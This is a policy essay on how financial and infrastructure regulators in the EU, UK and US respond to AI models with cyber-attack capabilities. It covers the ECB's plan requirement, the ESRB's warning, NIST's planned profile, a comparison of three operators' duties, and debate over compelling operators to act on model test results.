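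The European Central Bank (ECB) required each bank it directly supervises to submit a plan by 31 October, with named responsibilities, resources and dates. The chair of its supervisory board set this requirement in a letter to the banks' chief executives on 7 July, *Addressing AI-enabled cybersecurity threats* (Buch, 2026). The letter prioritised internet-facing systems, faster patching, monitoring and suppliers, and left the replacement of old technology for later. It is based on DORA and creates no new rule, but each bank's supervisors will track its progress. By 9 November, the ECB was assessing the plans and intended to share good practice with the industry (*Written overview for the exchange of views*, ECB, 2026).

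On the day of the letter, the European Systemic Risk Board (ESRB), which watches for threats to the whole financial system, published a formal warning, *Warning of the European Systemic Risk Board on systemic cyber risks* (2026). The warning describes how, if suppliers release too many critical patches at once, a bank must either leave some flaws open or test the patches less thoroughly and risk causing its own outage.

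The ESRB's supporting report, *Addressing frontier AI models with cyber capabilities from a financial stability perspective* (2026), is an example of a regulator using model test results. Its introduction cites AISI's range The Last Ones as evidence, stating that the latest models can complete every step, whereas models from the end of 2025 managed 34% on average. Both statements are fair, but the introduction omits that Mythos Preview finished the range in only some of its attempts, and that the range was a small network that nobody was defending. These omissions probably don't undermine the warning, since later models went on to beat a harder range every time, but they would matter to a bank that tried to take a probability from the report.

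Regulators also eased some demands on banks. Noonan and colleagues, citing unnamed sources, reported in May that the Federal Reserve and the OCC had paused some cyber examinations of the largest banks so that staff could work on the flaws Mythos was exposing. The OCC declined to comment. In Europe, the banking lobby AFME asked the ECB to delay inspections and simulated attacks and to cancel an annual questionnaire on IT risk, because all of these used the same specialists. The ECB postponed the questionnaire from September to February and agreed to consider other changes case by case.

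### Why finance moved faster than water

Financial supervisors already had powers broad enough to cover a threat that no legislator had foreseen. The ECB also had to send its letter to only just over a hundred banking groups, each with a team of supervisors who already knew the group. The US has about 50,000 community water systems, and the EPA has no comparable teams for them.

The banks could also respond. JPMorganChase had access to Mythos, and its chief executive said hundreds of people were working on the problem full time. But not all banks have such resources. Of the 961 banks that the OCC supervises, 695 have less than $1 billion in assets, and a small bank's resources may be closer to those of a rural water utility than to JPMorganChase's.

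AISI's finding applied more directly to banks than to water utilities. Most of what a bank could lose in a cyberattack sits on business networks like the ones AISI tested. A water regulator writing a similar letter would have had to explain what a test of business networks implied for chemical dosing, and nobody had run the tests needed to answer that.

Speed is also a poor guide to results. *ECB finds cyber and ICT weaknesses at most EU banks* (Walker, 2026) reported in November that the ECB's latest annual review had found deficiencies at 92% of lenders, nearly two years after DORA began to apply. Banks can therefore still have plenty to fix under a detailed law and close supervision, though they aren't necessarily worse protected than waterworks, since supervisors who look harder find more faults.

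### NIST's planned profile

US operators outside finance may eventually get guidance on the AI they use themselves. NIST has a voluntary AI Risk Management Framework for any organisation, and "profiles" that adapt it to particular settings. In April 2026, NIST announced a profile for critical infrastructure. *Concept Note* (Sheh and Stanley, 2026) describes a profile that would cover office computers, operational technology and industrial control systems, and point operators to specific practices for managing AI risks.

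The most useful part for a small operator may be the plan to help it state its requirements to vendors and developers. A water company could then ask, in terms the vendor also uses, for an assistant that fails safely when a sensor drops out. Sheh and Stanley want the profile to relate AI developers' definitions to those of plant engineers, and to deal with old equipment, widely scattered sites and the need for predictable behaviour. In the note, they call for rigorous testing of AI systems but don't discuss how an operator should use a developer's pre-release results.

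NIST's *Concept Note* gives no date for a draft of the profile. NIST was inviting operators and suppliers to join a group that would comment on the work when the note's web page was last updated, on 7 April. The finished profile will not be binding by itself, but it could become binding later if regulators refer to it or buyers write it into contracts.

### One finding, three operators

The three companies in the table all read on 1 December that GPT-6.2 Astra had taken over Zero Energy, a hardened business network, in all 12 runs. They are an electricity distributor with a million customers in Britain, a bank that the ECB directly supervises, and a private water utility that serves 8,000 people in a US state with no cybersecurity rules of its own for water utilities.

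| | UK electricity distributor | EU bank | Small US water utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Must do | Keep its security appropriate to the risk, which in practice means reviewing any assumption the result contradicts | Analyse what the result means for its resilience, and keep its plan for the ECB up to date | Certify its emergency plan by the end of December |
| May do | Choose the controls, or accept the risk with reasons | Choose the controls, and ask its supervisors to postpone less urgent work | Follow the NCSC's advice, and apply for free or subsidised help |
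| Can ignore | The Bill's reporting deadlines, until they take effect | The AI Act's high-risk rules, which don't cover attackers' models | As a matter of federal law, the test result |

The distributor answers to Ofgem, the energy regulator, and to the energy department. Neither can fine it merely for failing to read an AISI report, but both would ask what it had done since December if an intruder took over its office network next spring and reached the systems that control its substations. Ofgem also controls what the company may charge, so it can let customers pay for security that protects them. This partly addresses the externality problem, which a fine alone does not. The test result gives the distributor no reason to change its estimate of what an intruder could do to a breaker, because the test range had no plant equipment.

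The bank sent its plan to the ECB a month before AISI published the result. If the plan assumed that a well-secured internal network would withstand an attack for days, the bank should correct it now and tell its supervisors at their next discussion. The bank has some freedom over the details, because the ESAs' long annex of possible measures, from continuous scanning to decoy systems, creates no requirements, and DORA lets a bank scale its response to its size and risk. The bank can't count on being able to test its own software with the strongest models. The ESRB reported in the summer that Anthropic had withdrawn access to its latest models, citing US export controls.

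The utility had to certify its risk assessment by 30 June 2026, five months before the result, and the next one isn't due until 2031. The emergency plan has to build on the June assessment and doesn't have to mention AI, but a utility finishing its plan this month could sensibly add a page on running the works without its office network. The act applies to this utility because it serves 8,000 people, and wouldn't apply if it served 3,000.

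All three companies may have the same weakness, such as an old, unpatched server. The bank has to explain it to a supervisor, the distributor may have to, and the utility can leave it unfixed until 2031.

### Should the law compel operators to use test findings?

The case for requiring operators to act is that they don't bear the full cost of a failure. Separating its networks would cost the hypothetical water company £380,000 a year more than it saved, even though society would gain overall. Better information wouldn't close that gap, but an expected penalty of £380,000 a year would. With a maximum fine of £17 million, the company would have to believe it had about a 2.2% chance each year of being fined the full amount. If it thinks such fines are much rarer, the law won't change its decision.

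The ESRB adds that the least protected company in a connected system can endanger the rest. Voluntary schemes tend to attract companies that already take security seriously, so they are least likely to reach the least protected ones.

Opponents reply that law is too slow for this subject. The UK Bill entered Parliament in November 2025 and may not take full effect until 2028, about 26 months later. In February, AISI estimated that the length of hacking task a model could complete was doubling every 4.7 months. If that rate held throughout, the length would grow more than 40-fold over those 26 months. AISI does not forecast this, but even much slower progress would make a rule tied to a particular test score obsolete before it applied.

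Requiring operators to act also takes up the time of the staff who do the repairs. AFME's complaint was self-interested, but the ECB and, reportedly, the US regulators accepted enough of it to move some deadlines. The ESRB acknowledges that existing rules on testing and approving changes can slow urgent patches. Companies may be more candid when they are not being judged. Canepa reported for Reuters that an official presenting the Bank of England's view in July told reporters it was "not about issuing edicts" but about sharing what each side knew of the system's weaknesses. The information operators hand over also becomes a target for attackers. The US agencies promised to protect banks' most sensitive information, and the Federal Reserve (2026) said they would notify banks of a breach within 72 hours of discovering it.

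Much of this is an argument against detailed rules, which supporters of compulsion don't need. The ECB ordered each bank to produce a plan and left the contents largely to the bank. A similar duty for water or power could require an operator to review its assessment within, say, 60 days of a formal notice from the national cyber agency, and to record what it decided and who decided it. The duty would still work as the models change, because the agency, rather than the statute, would determine which findings matter. Complying would take a small utility a few days' work. The duty would not pay for repairs, so a utility with no money would document a weakness without fixing it. Legislators who want such weaknesses fixed have to find the funds.

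Requiring operators to act on raw test results would be a mistake. Results from a single range can mislead, and developers influence what many testers publish. An operator that had to respond to every score might also spend its budget on whichever threat was in the news and fail to practise its manual fallback.

### A central AI body or the sector's own regulator?

Governments disagree about who should decide which findings matter. A central body such as AISI or CAISI has access to models before release and specialists whom few sector regulators could hire. A model is the same whether it is used against a railway or a bank, so fourteen UK regulators testing it separately would mostly repeat one another's work. A central body is also better placed to notice when hospitals, banks and water companies all depend on the same model.

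Sector regulators know what happens when the service stops, which waterworks can run by hand, and which town has a single treatment plant. They also have the legal powers. Ofgem can inspect and fine a distributor, whereas AISI can publish a finding but can't order anyone to patch a server. A sector regulator also has to deal with the side effects of its demands, so one responsible for both water quality and cyber security will hesitate to order an update that could stop the dosing pumps.

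Sector regulators can draw on outside expertise, as the ESRB did when it used AISI's results. However, the ESRB's introduction left out conditions that a specialist would have insisted on. A central body can hire a few water engineers, but not enough to know every plant.

Under Executive Order 14409, the director of the NSA both sets the standard for a covered frontier model and decides which models meet it. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) argues that this puts too much in one agency, because nobody outside the process can catch a mistake. It proposes that federally funded research centres, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, assess the models independently, while the agencies keep the final decision. It also recommends that NIST publish the criteria for becoming a trusted partner, so that an infrastructure company could find out whether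 it qualifies. Independent assessment would take time, and the scheme allows the government only 30 days, but these centres already have the secure buildings and the staff.

Splitting the work between a central testing body and the sector regulators seems better than giving it all to one of them. The central body would test the model and publish the test conditions along with the score. Each sector regulator would decide what the result means for its operators, and commission a test on the sector's own equipment where the general test doesn't cover it. In the UK, the NCSC already does part of the translation between the two. The arrangement would be weakest for US water utilities, because the federal regulator's attempt to inspect their cyber security failed and no other body has taken on the job.
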